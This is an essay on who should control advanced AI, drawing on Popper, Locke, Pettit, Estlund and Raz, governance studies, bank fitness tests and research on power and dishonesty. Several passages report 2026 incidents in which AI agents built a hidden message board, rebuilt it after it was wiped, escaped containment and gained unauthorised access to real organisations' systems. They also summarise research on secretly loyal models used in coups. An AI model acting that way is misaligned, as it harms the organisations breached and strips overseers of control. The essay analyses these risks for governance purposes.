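America's allies have bargaining power. According to Belfield, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making advanced chips, and together with Europe and Canada they could threaten to start their own project. He doubts the threat is very credible, because the Asian allies depend on American military protection.

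Votes would also mean little if the computers were in Nevada and the American government ignored the result. In discussing a separate agreement on chips, Belfield describes a safeguard under which the chips for a training run would work only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic key. This would give each party a real veto, but engineers still have to develop the hardware, and one government could stop the whole project.

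### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owned shares in AI companies would still buy their products and enforce the law against them. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that DeHaven concludes the government could not stay neutral if it also held their shares. An official who ordered the recall of a popular model might cause a fund that paid for her own state's schools to lose billions.

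Schneier on Security makes the same objection to the Sanders fund and points to Norway, where the government's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. The essay recommends taxing AI companies instead, for example on the energy their data centres use.

Norway is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the Norwegian state also taxes oil profits heavily and would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. A government that taxed data centres' energy would likewise gain from having more data centres. Any way of sharing AI's profits gives the state some reason to want them, though owning half of a company creates a larger interest, which grows as soon as the share price rises.

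Kalash would reduce the conflict by keeping the shares away from the officials who buy or regulate AI. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended. The fund would either take no board seats or fill them with independent fiduciaries who have a narrow financial mandate. Competition authorities and courts would keep all their powers over the company. The government would buy AI through open tenders and promise no automatic rescue.

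These protections make sense for a fund meant only to produce income, but they would defeat the purpose of one meant to give the public control, because a shareholder without votes can't delay a release. Fiduciaries with a narrow financial mandate might even press for an early release.

Most of the difficulty comes from combining the two aims in one fund. They can be separated, as at Anthropic, where a trust elects directors through a share that has no claim on profits. A public body could hold a similar share, with a vote on specified safety decisions, while a separate fund held non-voting stock and paid the dividends. Its members would then gain nothing from a hasty release. The politicians who appointed them might still benefit from one if a bigger dividend was due before an election, so the members would need fixed terms and the kind of protection from dismissal that Sanders's bill gives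 its commissioners.

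## The case for public consent and the power to remove

Supporters of public consent think the first question is how people could take control of advanced AI back from whoever has it. They would ask who should have control only after that, whereas the other four positions all start there.

This view is hardest to defend when the developer is good. Suppose that for ten years a founder has tested every model honestly, kept every promise and delayed several releases at great cost to herself. She holds most of the votes in her company, and nobody outside it can remove her. Four philosophers give different reasons for thinking something is still wrong.

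### Popper's question

Plato asked who should rule and answered that the best people should. In his ideal city, philosopher kings would govern, and their knowledge would keep them incorruptible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Popper thought that later thinkers, including Marx, kept Plato's question and changed only the answer.

According to NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023), Popper proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In *From the archives*, a 1988 article for The Economist, he narrowed the question to how people can get rid of bad rulers without violence.

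He argued that every way of choosing rulers, including a popular vote, will sometimes produce a bad one. A better selection method makes such mistakes rarer, but the power to remove rulers limits the harm whenever one occurs. He thought dismissal by majority vote was the best procedure anyone had yet invented, though he did not think majorities were usually right.

The founder's ten good years show that the choice of leader has turned out well so far, but they don't protect anyone if she changes or dies and leaves her shares to a reckless nephew. Popper also mentions that the ancient Athenians could banish a citizen as a precaution, without a trial. A public with a similar power over the founder wouldn't have to prove her unfit, which would be hard when she controls most of the evidence.

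But voters can also remove the wrong person. Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* raises the question of what happens when the people voted out are the ones who believe in democracy. A public annoyed by the founder's delays might replace her with someone who never delays anything. Popper could accept this, because voters can correct their mistake at the next election. That answer works less well for AI, because if the new leader lets criminals copy a dangerous model, no later vote can undo that. The power to remove leaders therefore needs to come with a power to stop particular decisions in advance.

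### A trust that the people can revoke

John Locke defended private property, but he did not think rulers owned their power. In his *Second Treatise*, he calls the legislature "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends". If lawmakers betray those ends, he argues, their power returns to the people who gave it to them.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the founder got her votes from investors, so the public never gave her any power it could take back. But Locke also argued that people cannot give anyone absolute power over their lives, because they have no right to destroy themselves and cannot give away a right they lack. If people can't give the founder that power, she can't acquire it by buying chips. This supports a public claim over decisions that endanger lives, though not over subscription prices.

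Locke also argues that people need protection before a harm if the law could not repair it, and can otherwise wait for a court, however much money is involved. A traveller carrying less than a shilling may kill a robber who threatens him with a sword, because no court could bring the traveller back to life. If someone merely refuses to return £100 the traveller left with him, the traveller must go to court. On this reasoning, a model that could kill thousands needs a check before release, while lawsuits are enough for one that loses its customers' savings.

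Critics said that a right of removal would make every government unstable. Locke replied in 1689 that people put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and revolt only after "a long train of Abuses" reveals a design against them. His reply is less reassuring for advanced AI if a developer could do irreversible harm within a week, before people had seen enough abuses to act.

Trusting a good ruler with unchecked power can also make it harder to restrain a worse successor. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke observes that the English let their wisest princes act without the direction of the law because those princes used the power well. Weaker successors then claimed the same power as a right of their office. Similarly, if regulators leave the founder alone for ten years because she deserves it, they may, out of habit, fail to question her nephew when he takes over.

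### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) discusses an enslaved man whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the man is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while his master allows it. He has reason to flatter his master and watch his moods. Pettit calls this domination, and defines freedom as non-domination rather than non-interference.

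A master can't free someone by being kind, because kindness affects how he uses his power but doesn't give that person any control over it.

The farmer in the earlier example is in a milder version of the enslaved man's position if only the founder's good character protects him from a cyberattack on his electricity supply. Independent trustees wouldn't necessarily improve his position, because if he can't challenge them either, he depends on several people's good will instead of one person's.

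The comparison has limits, because a master can order a slave about, whereas the founder only exposes the farmer to a risk, as the farmer's government might by building a badly designed dam. Critics of Pettit also point out that any large enough group of neighbours could band together and dominate someone, so nobody can be completely free in his sense. His argument works better as a matter of degree, with outsiders having a stronger complaint the more harm a developer could do to them without anyone being able to stop it.

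### Knowing better and being the boss

David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a society should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines everyone else replying to them: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a nutritionist at the next table may be right that you shouldn't eat your pudding, but that doesn't give her the authority to forbid it.

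Estlund thinks authority over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also worry that a group chosen for its education shares an unnoticed bias whose harm could outweigh the benefit of its knowledge. Democracy avoids ranking citizens, and Estlund argues that it can still make better decisions than chance.

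The founder's record suggests she would decide well. Even so, a reasonable person might not accept her as the one who decides, because she profits from releasing advanced AI systems or because he thinks nobody should be building them. Her expertise is a reason for him to listen to her, but it doesn't give her the right to decide which risks he faces.

Estlund allows some authority without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to take her orders, but on Estlund's view he still has a duty to obey, because refusing to agree would be wrong. If the founder learned that a stolen model was about to attack hospitals, she might have similar authority over the people who could help her stop it, but only until the emergency ended.

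### Raz's reply

Joseph Raz gave the best reply on behalf of a steward in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which treats authority as a service. Someone has authority over me if following her instructions, rather than my own judgement, would help me act better on the reasons I already have.

Raz gives the example of an arbitrator. Two people ask her to settle a dispute, and she should decide on the reasons that already apply to them. They should then follow her ruling instead of going back over those reasons, or there was no point in asking her. In Raz's theory, the value of the service justifies authority and consent is not normally needed, so knowing better can sometimes give a person authority over others.

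An AI steward would come closest to meeting this test by coordinating developers. Suppose five companies would all like to slow down, but none will do it unless the others do. A steward who could see all their test results might name a date on which everyone had to pause. By obeying her, each company would do what it already had reason to do. For this to work:

1. She must judge the danger better than the companies would on their own.
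2. She must decide on reasons that apply to them, such as avoiding a catastrophe, and not to benefit a company of her own.
3. The companies must actually follow her, since otherwise she coordinates nothing.
4. It must matter more to get the decision right than for people to make it themselves. Raz added this condition in later work.

Even a steward who met all four would have authority only over some people and some questions. Raz thought a government might have authority on drug safety over most people, but not over a pharmacologist who knew more than it did. Being good at assessing cyberattacks wouldn't entitle the steward to decide how much surveillance a country should accept. Citizens may have good reason to decide that together, even if they decide it less well than the steward would.

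The test also barely applies to the farmer. The founder doesn't tell him to do anything when she releases a model, so it doesn't matter whether he would do well to follow her instructions. She needs some other justification for putting him at risk.

A steward could also lose her judgement. On Raz's theory, she would then lose her authority, but she would keep the computers until somebody took them away. His theory makes a good case for an expert who coordinates developers, but others would still need to be able to remove that expert.

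### How developers measure up

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a perfectly benevolent AI system could still face a crisis of legitimacy. The paper uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that those in power hold it rightfully. Social media companies, for example, let far more people publish their views, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules.

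Abiri wants institutions that people already recognise as lawmakers to set the rules for powerful AI, in language that ordinary people can follow. He also wants people to be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer who can correct them. Under one of his proposals, a public body would write and amend the principles that guide a model, as Anthropic now does for Claude. Even an excellent appeals panel set up by the founder would not be enough. Abiri makes the same point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, which he says can make Meta's use of its power fairer without justifying why Meta should have that power.

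Believing that someone has a right to rule doesn't give them that right. Abiri cites research in China which found that the outward forms of law made people more accepting of policies, including online censorship, even without independent courts. A developer could win the same kind of acceptance with impressive-looking procedures. Abiri recognises this danger, and his demand that the public write the rules answers Estlund better than acceptance alone would.

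Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies six tests from political theory to existing arrangements for governing AI, and rates them strong, adequate, strained or failing. His test of non-domination, which comes from Pettit, is whether the people affected can challenge, review and override decisions. Four of the arrangements show the contrast:

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination | Power to correct |
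|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained |

These ratings are one person's judgements. Rost warns that he cannot tell from six cases whether the low ratings come from the power of the newest models or from rules that developers can rewrite at will. Rating voluntary commitments separately also makes developers look less constrained than they are, since the European Commission can demand that they withdraw a model.

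Medical devices are a useful comparison because patients don't elect the regulator. Patients still have some control because they can refuse treatment, and doctors can ignore a device's advice. The regulator can also recall the device. But the farmer can't refuse a cyberattack, so the regulator would need to protect him more than it protects a patient.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask who inside a company can stop a dangerous system, who outside can do so, and what happens when AI develops faster than anyone can check it. They want developers to answer with a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, and to say so if nobody has tested it.

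They also propose putting an independent supervisor inside each company, paid from a pooled fund. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. As far as they can tell, no developer has yet said who outside the company could stop anything. The closest example may be the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, though the Foundation is only partly independent of OpenAI.

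A supervisor may still not act in time. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, so a supervisor told only then would have been two months late.

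This supervisor would also be an expert with a veto, so having one would not amount to public consent. Under Pettit's standard, the people affected would need some way to challenge the supervisor too. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the details of the supervisor's accountability to a later contract and, eventually, a law.

### What the public wants

Surveys published in 2025 suggest that Americans want outside checks on AI but don't much trust the institutions that might provide them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

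In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Seventy-two per cent also wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. But testing a model is different from deciding whether to release it, so that preference doesn't show that they want experts to control AI.

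Trust in governments also varies widely between countries. Pew asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89 per cent did, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece.

These answers don't authorise anyone to control AI, because agreeing with a pollster is not consent. But they fit Popper's approach well, since someone who distrusts both the companies and the government has little reason to give either of them power that nobody can take back.

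### When leaders no longer need other people

The power to remove a leader depends on people being willing to enforce it. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers to guard him, police to arrest his opponents and officials to carry out his orders. In August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

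*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. It describes three main dangers:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- Someone at a developer could train a model to serve him secretly. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might later install those models in its armed forces.
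- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several groups to have access to the most powerful systems. Their argument is a forecast. A leader could not do without soldiers until robots and AI had taken over much of an army's work, so legislatures would have some time to respond. After that, a law allowing voters to remove him might be impossible to enforce, and Locke's last resort, resistance by the majority, might fail too.

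A company's staff are also a check on its leaders. OpenAI's employees helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave, and they could make the same threat over a reckless release. That threat would be much less effective if AI did most of their work. But employees can also protect a leader from the board, as they did in Altman's case, so losing this check wouldn't always make a company less safe.

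The forum essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people would at first be responsible for checking whether a secretly trained AGI could be trusted. It also describes how well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to power. They might fear that giving it up would lead to a trial for reckless decisions they had already made, and ask the AI how to avoid one. The essay calls for companies to publish what their internal models can do and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test them.

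A commenter on the essay replies that nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity, so a public process for setting an AI's goals would either be badly flawed or be subverted by a government. This is a serious objection to a worldwide vote on an AI's values, but less so to a public power of removal, because people who disagree about the ideal future can still agree that someone should no longer be in charge. Popper quotes Pericles, the Athenian statesman, as saying that although only a few people may be able to devise a policy, everyone can judge it.

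This doesn't settle who gets to vote. An American election could remove an American official, but the farmer abroad would have no say in it. He would need his own government to have a vote in an international body, or at least the power to keep dangerous systems out of his country's electricity grid.

### Racing and delay

One drawback of dispersed power, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, is that each company or country can slow only its own work. A single trustworthy steward in charge of all advanced AI could stop the race.

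A steward could restrain the race among AI developers and still be removable. A single national laboratory could answer to an elected legislature, while five rival companies could each have a founder whom nobody can dismiss. The race is a good reason for common rules or a coordinator of the kind Raz's theory supports, but it does little to justify making that coordinator permanent.

Public scrutiny could still put a careful country at a disadvantage if its rival ignored its own public. The essay on secret training addresses this worry. Its author used to think that openness would make the race worse, but now expects rivals to go as fast as they can anyway, and expects China to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. Rivals have also sometimes agreed to check each other, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's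 inspectors visit their missile sites.

The amount of delay depends on how many people it takes to stop a release. For example, suppose each overseer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe releases and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of five can stop a release | 41% | 0.03% |
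| It takes three of five to stop a release | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Letting any one overseer stop a release catches nearly every dangerous model but also blocks many safe ones. A sensible compromise would let any one of them order a two-week pause and require three to extend it. This would delay many safe models slightly but permanently block few. The pause would also give the other overseers time to find a danger they had missed. The overseers would probably rely on some of the same tests and make some of the same mistakes, so five of them would be less reliable than the table suggests.

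Sharing control also makes it harder to assign blame. Popper criticized coalition governments because each party can blame the others, and voters can't tell whom to punish. After an AI disaster, the founder, the trustees, the supervisor and the minister could also blame one another. One named person should therefore make each important decision, even if several others can stop it.

Some decisions can't wait for a committee. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, the founder should be able to withdraw it immediately and explain herself afterwards. A new release can usually wait two weeks. The hardest case is an urgent release, such as a model that could help those hospitals fix a weakness before attackers find it. The overseers could let the hospitals use it immediately while deciding whether anyone else should have it.

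## Can trustworthiness be recognised, and does it survive power?

Good leaders are still worth looking for even if bad ones can be removed, especially if a single decision about advanced AI could do irreversible harm. Whoever chooses has to tell trustworthy candidates from the rest, and needs some reason to think the winner will stay trustworthy in office.

### What a good test can show

Suppose a hundred people want to control an AI developer, and sixty of them are trustworthy. A panel studies their records, talks to their former colleagues and asks the candidates how they would handle hard cases. It passes 90 per cent of the trustworthy candidates and 20 per cent of the others. That makes 54 trustworthy people and 8 untrustworthy ones, so 87 per cent of those who pass are trustworthy.

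If power attracts worse candidates, and only 30 of the hundred are trustworthy, then 27 trustworthy people and 14 untrustworthy ones pass the same test. The trustworthy share of those who pass drops to 66 per cent, so a panel that picked one of them at random would choose an untrustworthy person about one time in three.

The test is weaker when candidates know what the panel is looking for. A dishonest candidate can hire a coach, line up friendly references and learn to talk about caution, while an honest one has little to change. The table shows the share of successful candidates who are trustworthy, with and without coaching that lets half of all untrustworthy candidates pass.

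| Trustworthy candidates in the pool | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 87% | 73% |
| 30 in 100 | 66% | 44% |

A test can also distort the behaviour it measures if the people being tested know about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing to operate on very sick people. Similarly, a developer that expected outsiders to count its reported accidents could score well by not looking for any. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, by asking whether the people who made it disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing.

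A second test helps if it catches untrustworthy people whom the first missed. With thirty trustworthy candidates in the hundred and no coaching, using two independent tests of the same quality would raise the trustworthy share of those who pass from 66 to about 90 per cent. But a charming liar may pass both for the same reason. The most useful evidence is therefore hard to fake, such as how someone behaved when honesty was against their interests or when they thought nobody would find out.

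These numbers are invented, and real people are trustworthy about some things and not others. But a panel still needs to know how trustworthy its applicants tend to be, as well as how accurate its test is, and nobody has measured either for people seeking control of advanced AI.

### How the law tests bank owners

Banking supervisors already judge whether people are fit to control something they legally own. In the European Union, anyone who wants to acquire 10 per cent or more of a bank must first notify the supervisor, which normally has 60 working days to object. The supervisor looks at the buyer's reputation and finances, the reputation and experience of the people who would run the bank, whether the bank would still meet its legal requirements, and any sign of money laundering. In the euro area, the European Central Bank makes the final decision.

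Supervisors can also act after the purchase. If an owner's influence threatens the sound management of the bank, they can have his voting rights suspended, though he keeps his shares. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator suspend an unfit founder's votes without confiscating his wealth, which is close to what the condition version of the stewardship thesis requires.

British regulators assess senior bank managers on their honesty and reputation, their competence, and their financial soundness. Since 2016, banks have also had to check at least once a year that these managers are still fit for the job.

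Most public evidence on how well such tests work comes from their failures. In 2010, the British regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers badly underestimated the size of its assets when a parliamentary committee questioned him. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the approval system of the time gave a largely illusory impression of control over individuals.

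Honesty is harder to test than experience. Regulators approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays in 2015, and fined him in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they decided to ban him from senior posts in finance over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, long after he had left the bank.

But such cases include only the untrustworthy people who passed. Nobody can observe how rejected candidates would have run a bank, and some weak candidates withdraw before the supervisor can refuse them, or never apply. So the tests may keep out many bad owners without leaving evidence of it.

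An AI regulator would have a harder job than a bank supervisor. Bankers have failed in much the same ways for centuries, so a supervisor knows to ask about bad loans and missing cash. Nobody has yet controlled an AI system much more capable than today's, so no candidate has a record of doing it well.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers have a record of keeping or abandoning promises and of handling smaller failures, and the events of 2026 added a good deal to it. O'Neill's three tests of competence, honesty and reliability give different results when applied to this record.

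In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change counts against Anthropic's reliability, because a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. It is little evidence of dishonesty, since Anthropic made the change openly.

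Anthropic's defenders can reasonably defend the new policy by arguing that a company which pauses alone may just hand the lead to less careful rivals, and that withdrawing a promise is better than breaking it. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the old promise, so it had reason to foresee the problem. On Hawley's account, a trustworthy person is careful about what she promises.

The unauthorised actions of AI agents that year are mainly evidence about the companies' competence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using to communicate, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.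 Neither company had reliably contained its models or noticed promptly when they got out.

Both companies look better on honesty. They published what they found, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own, although only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to. Ranking developers by how many incidents they have reported would be a mistake, because a company that has reported none may not have searched. If customers and regulators punish only the companies that disclose incidents, they will teach the others to keep quiet.

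Employees have been frank as well. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's testing of its own alignment work, has said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. This reflects poorly on the company's competence, but it suggests a culture in which a senior researcher can admit such a problem publicly and keep his job. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

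The companies also paused some of their work. Besides its August pause over Astra, OpenAI stopped some training in September after another agent got past its controls. It then shelved the public release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments.

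These pauses cost money, which makes them better evidence of trustworthiness than a speech. But an untrustworthy developer might also have paused with regulators and reporters watching. Suppose 90 per cent of trustworthy developers would pause in that position, and so would 70 per cent of the others. Someone who thought a developer was 60 per cent likely to be trustworthy should raise that estimate only to 66 per cent after seeing it pause. A pause that nobody had demanded, over a danger that nobody outside the company knew about, would be much more convincing.

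In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues still listed embedded evaluators among the previous month's proposals. The promises are only a few weeks old, so they are evidence of intentions but not yet of reliability. Reliability will be easier to judge once each company has named the evaluators, said when they started and published how many decisions changed because of them. Even then, access alone would let evaluators warn the company or the public, but not stop anything.

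Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Careless companies could sign it as easily as careful ones, so a signature doesn't help anyone tell them apart. But outsiders can later check whether a company has kept its public promises, such as appointing an auditor.

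### Whether power attracts dishonest people

The selection example assumed that power might attract worse candidates. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) tested this idea in five studies with 1,366 people, focusing on dominance, a tendency to push others around to get one's way.

In one study, 204 students threw a die in private and received raffle tickets according to the scores they reported. Students who were more dominant reported higher scores, which suggests that more of them lied. In another study, 179 working adults needed a total of 14 from five virtual throws to qualify for some better-paid work. The throws always came to 12, but 35 per cent of the adults lied and claimed 14 or more.

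The people with power at work were slightly more dominant and were also more likely to lie. Once Kim and Guinote controlled for dominance, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that powerful people may seem dishonest because dominant people seek power, rather than because power changes people.

But adding dominance and prestige to the analysis shrank the estimated effect of power by only about a sixth. The estimate was already uncertain, so this small drop was enough to push it below the usual threshold. The study therefore gives weaker support to the claim that dominance explains dishonesty among the powerful than to the claim that dominant people lie more. The bosses' average dominance score was also only 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, so candidates for power may be worse than average without being as bad as in the thirty-in-a-hundred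 example.

### Whether power changes people

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues asked whether power affects good and bad people differently. They measured people's moral identity, meaning how much being fair, caring or generous mattered to their sense of who they were.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment in which 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100 in a lottery, but if the group took too many, the lottery would be cancelled. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong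 one took 5.5.

A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. Assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had recently cheated their employer if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. If this is right, a panel that could measure moral identity would gain a lot, because power would make the people with a strong one behave better. But the survey relied on people admitting to cheating, and the students had only remembered having power.

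In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people real power over money. They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly appointed 162 as leaders. Each leader decided how to divide money with anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. Leaders could keep the default split, share more equally, or take 60 points from their followers to gain 50 themselves. Some leaders could also take 180 points to gain 150.

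| Leader's power | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In a second experiment, 168 leaders first said what a responsible leader would do, and 4 per cent named the selfish option. They then made fifteen decisions. Partway through, some received two extra followers, and later the more lucrative fourth option. Among the leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

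Bendahan and colleagues had also measured honesty with a personality test several weeks earlier. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their honesty did not detectably protect them from the effect of extra power. A panel using that test would have picked people who began well but might have behaved worse later.

Another possible explanation is that leaders found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. When a leader took 60 points, a single follower lost all 60, while three followers lost only 20 each. The fourth option was also three times as profitable. In the second experiment, selfishness rose only slightly when leaders received more followers, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. It rose much more when the fourth option appeared.

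In the experiments, more power therefore came with greater temptation and with harm spread thinly across people. That makes the experiments weaker evidence about what power does to character, but they may still be relevant to AI, where a hasty release can greatly benefit a few people while exposing millions to a small risk. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) also found that leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning.

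### Which of these findings hold up

Many psychologists, including DeCelles and colleagues, have studied power by asking people to remember having it. Later attempts to replicate such work have had mixed results. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies. In the first two, common methods meant to make people feel powerful, including recalling a memory, had no significant effect on how powerful they felt. Lammers and colleagues argue that the recall method works when the memory comes to mind easily, which could explain some of the failures.

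Other findings have shrunk or disappeared in larger samples. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 people instead of 113. It did not find the original effect on people's readiness to act. It found only part of the effect on stereotyping, and that part was much weaker. Bendahan and colleagues cite research from 2012 linking high social status to unethical behaviour, but *Social status and unethical behavior* reports that two large replications of that research's field studies found no such link. Status isn't the same as power, but the failed replications remove one piece of evidence for their theory.

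Testosterone seems a poor basis for testing who is fit to hold power. Bendahan and colleagues found that extra power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone. However, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a large study of young adults, found no relation between testosterone in their hair and how much money they shared. The study did not vary participants' power, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result.

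None of these studies repeated Bendahan and colleagues' experiments, which deserve more weight than the recall studies because they involved real power and real money. But the leaders were students who briefly held power over people they couldn't identify. A founder who has run a company for ten years has a reputation, colleagues and a cause she may believe in, and any of these could make her behave better or worse.

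Even modest changes in character would matter to a panel. If 87 per cent of successful candidates were trustworthy when appointed and a fifth of those later became untrustworthy, only 70 per cent would still be trustworthy. For the worse pool, the figure would fall from 66 to 53 per cent.

### When the choice of leader matters most

Countries often change leaders when things are already going badly, which makes it hard to learn from history how much a leader matters. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so a lasting change in the economy afterwards is more likely to result from the change of leader.

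Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction, since in an average a good successor might cancel out a bad one elsewhere. Growth did change by more than usual, and they estimated that a moderately better or worse leader (one standard deviation) changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot for a national economy.

The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially those with few limits on the leader's power, and there was no clear effect in democracies. China's economy, for example, grew much faster in the decades after Mao Zedong died in 1976. When a democratic leader dies, the successor usually faces the same legislature and courts, and perhaps many of the same advisers.

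Economic growth is a poor proxy for safety, and companies differ from countries. But if the pattern carries over, who controls a developer will matter more when one founder can outvote everyone else than when a board, a regulator and the courts can each stop a bad decision. A reliable test of character would then be most needed where a wrong choice would be hardest to undo. Limits on a leader's power also have a drawback, since they restrain good leaders as well as bad ones.

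### A ruler with nothing to fear

The experiments and the history both concern people with limited power. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, published on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it debated a more extreme case, in which one person or a handful of people command an obedient superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising their statements around ten times to answer each other, and still disagreed when they published.

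Herd's position is that "secure power probably purifies". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm, even if they care much more about themselves.
2. Past rulers behaved badly largely because they feared rivals and had to compete for wealth.
3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.
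4. People's characters change with their circumstances, so a basically decent ruler would become better over the years, helped by an AI that told him the truth.

Herd acknowledges that truly horrible people exist and are overrepresented in positions of power. He estimates the risk of a horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent for the individuals most likely to gain control, but says he is very unsure. He thinks a small group would be safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes could dilute those of a sadist.

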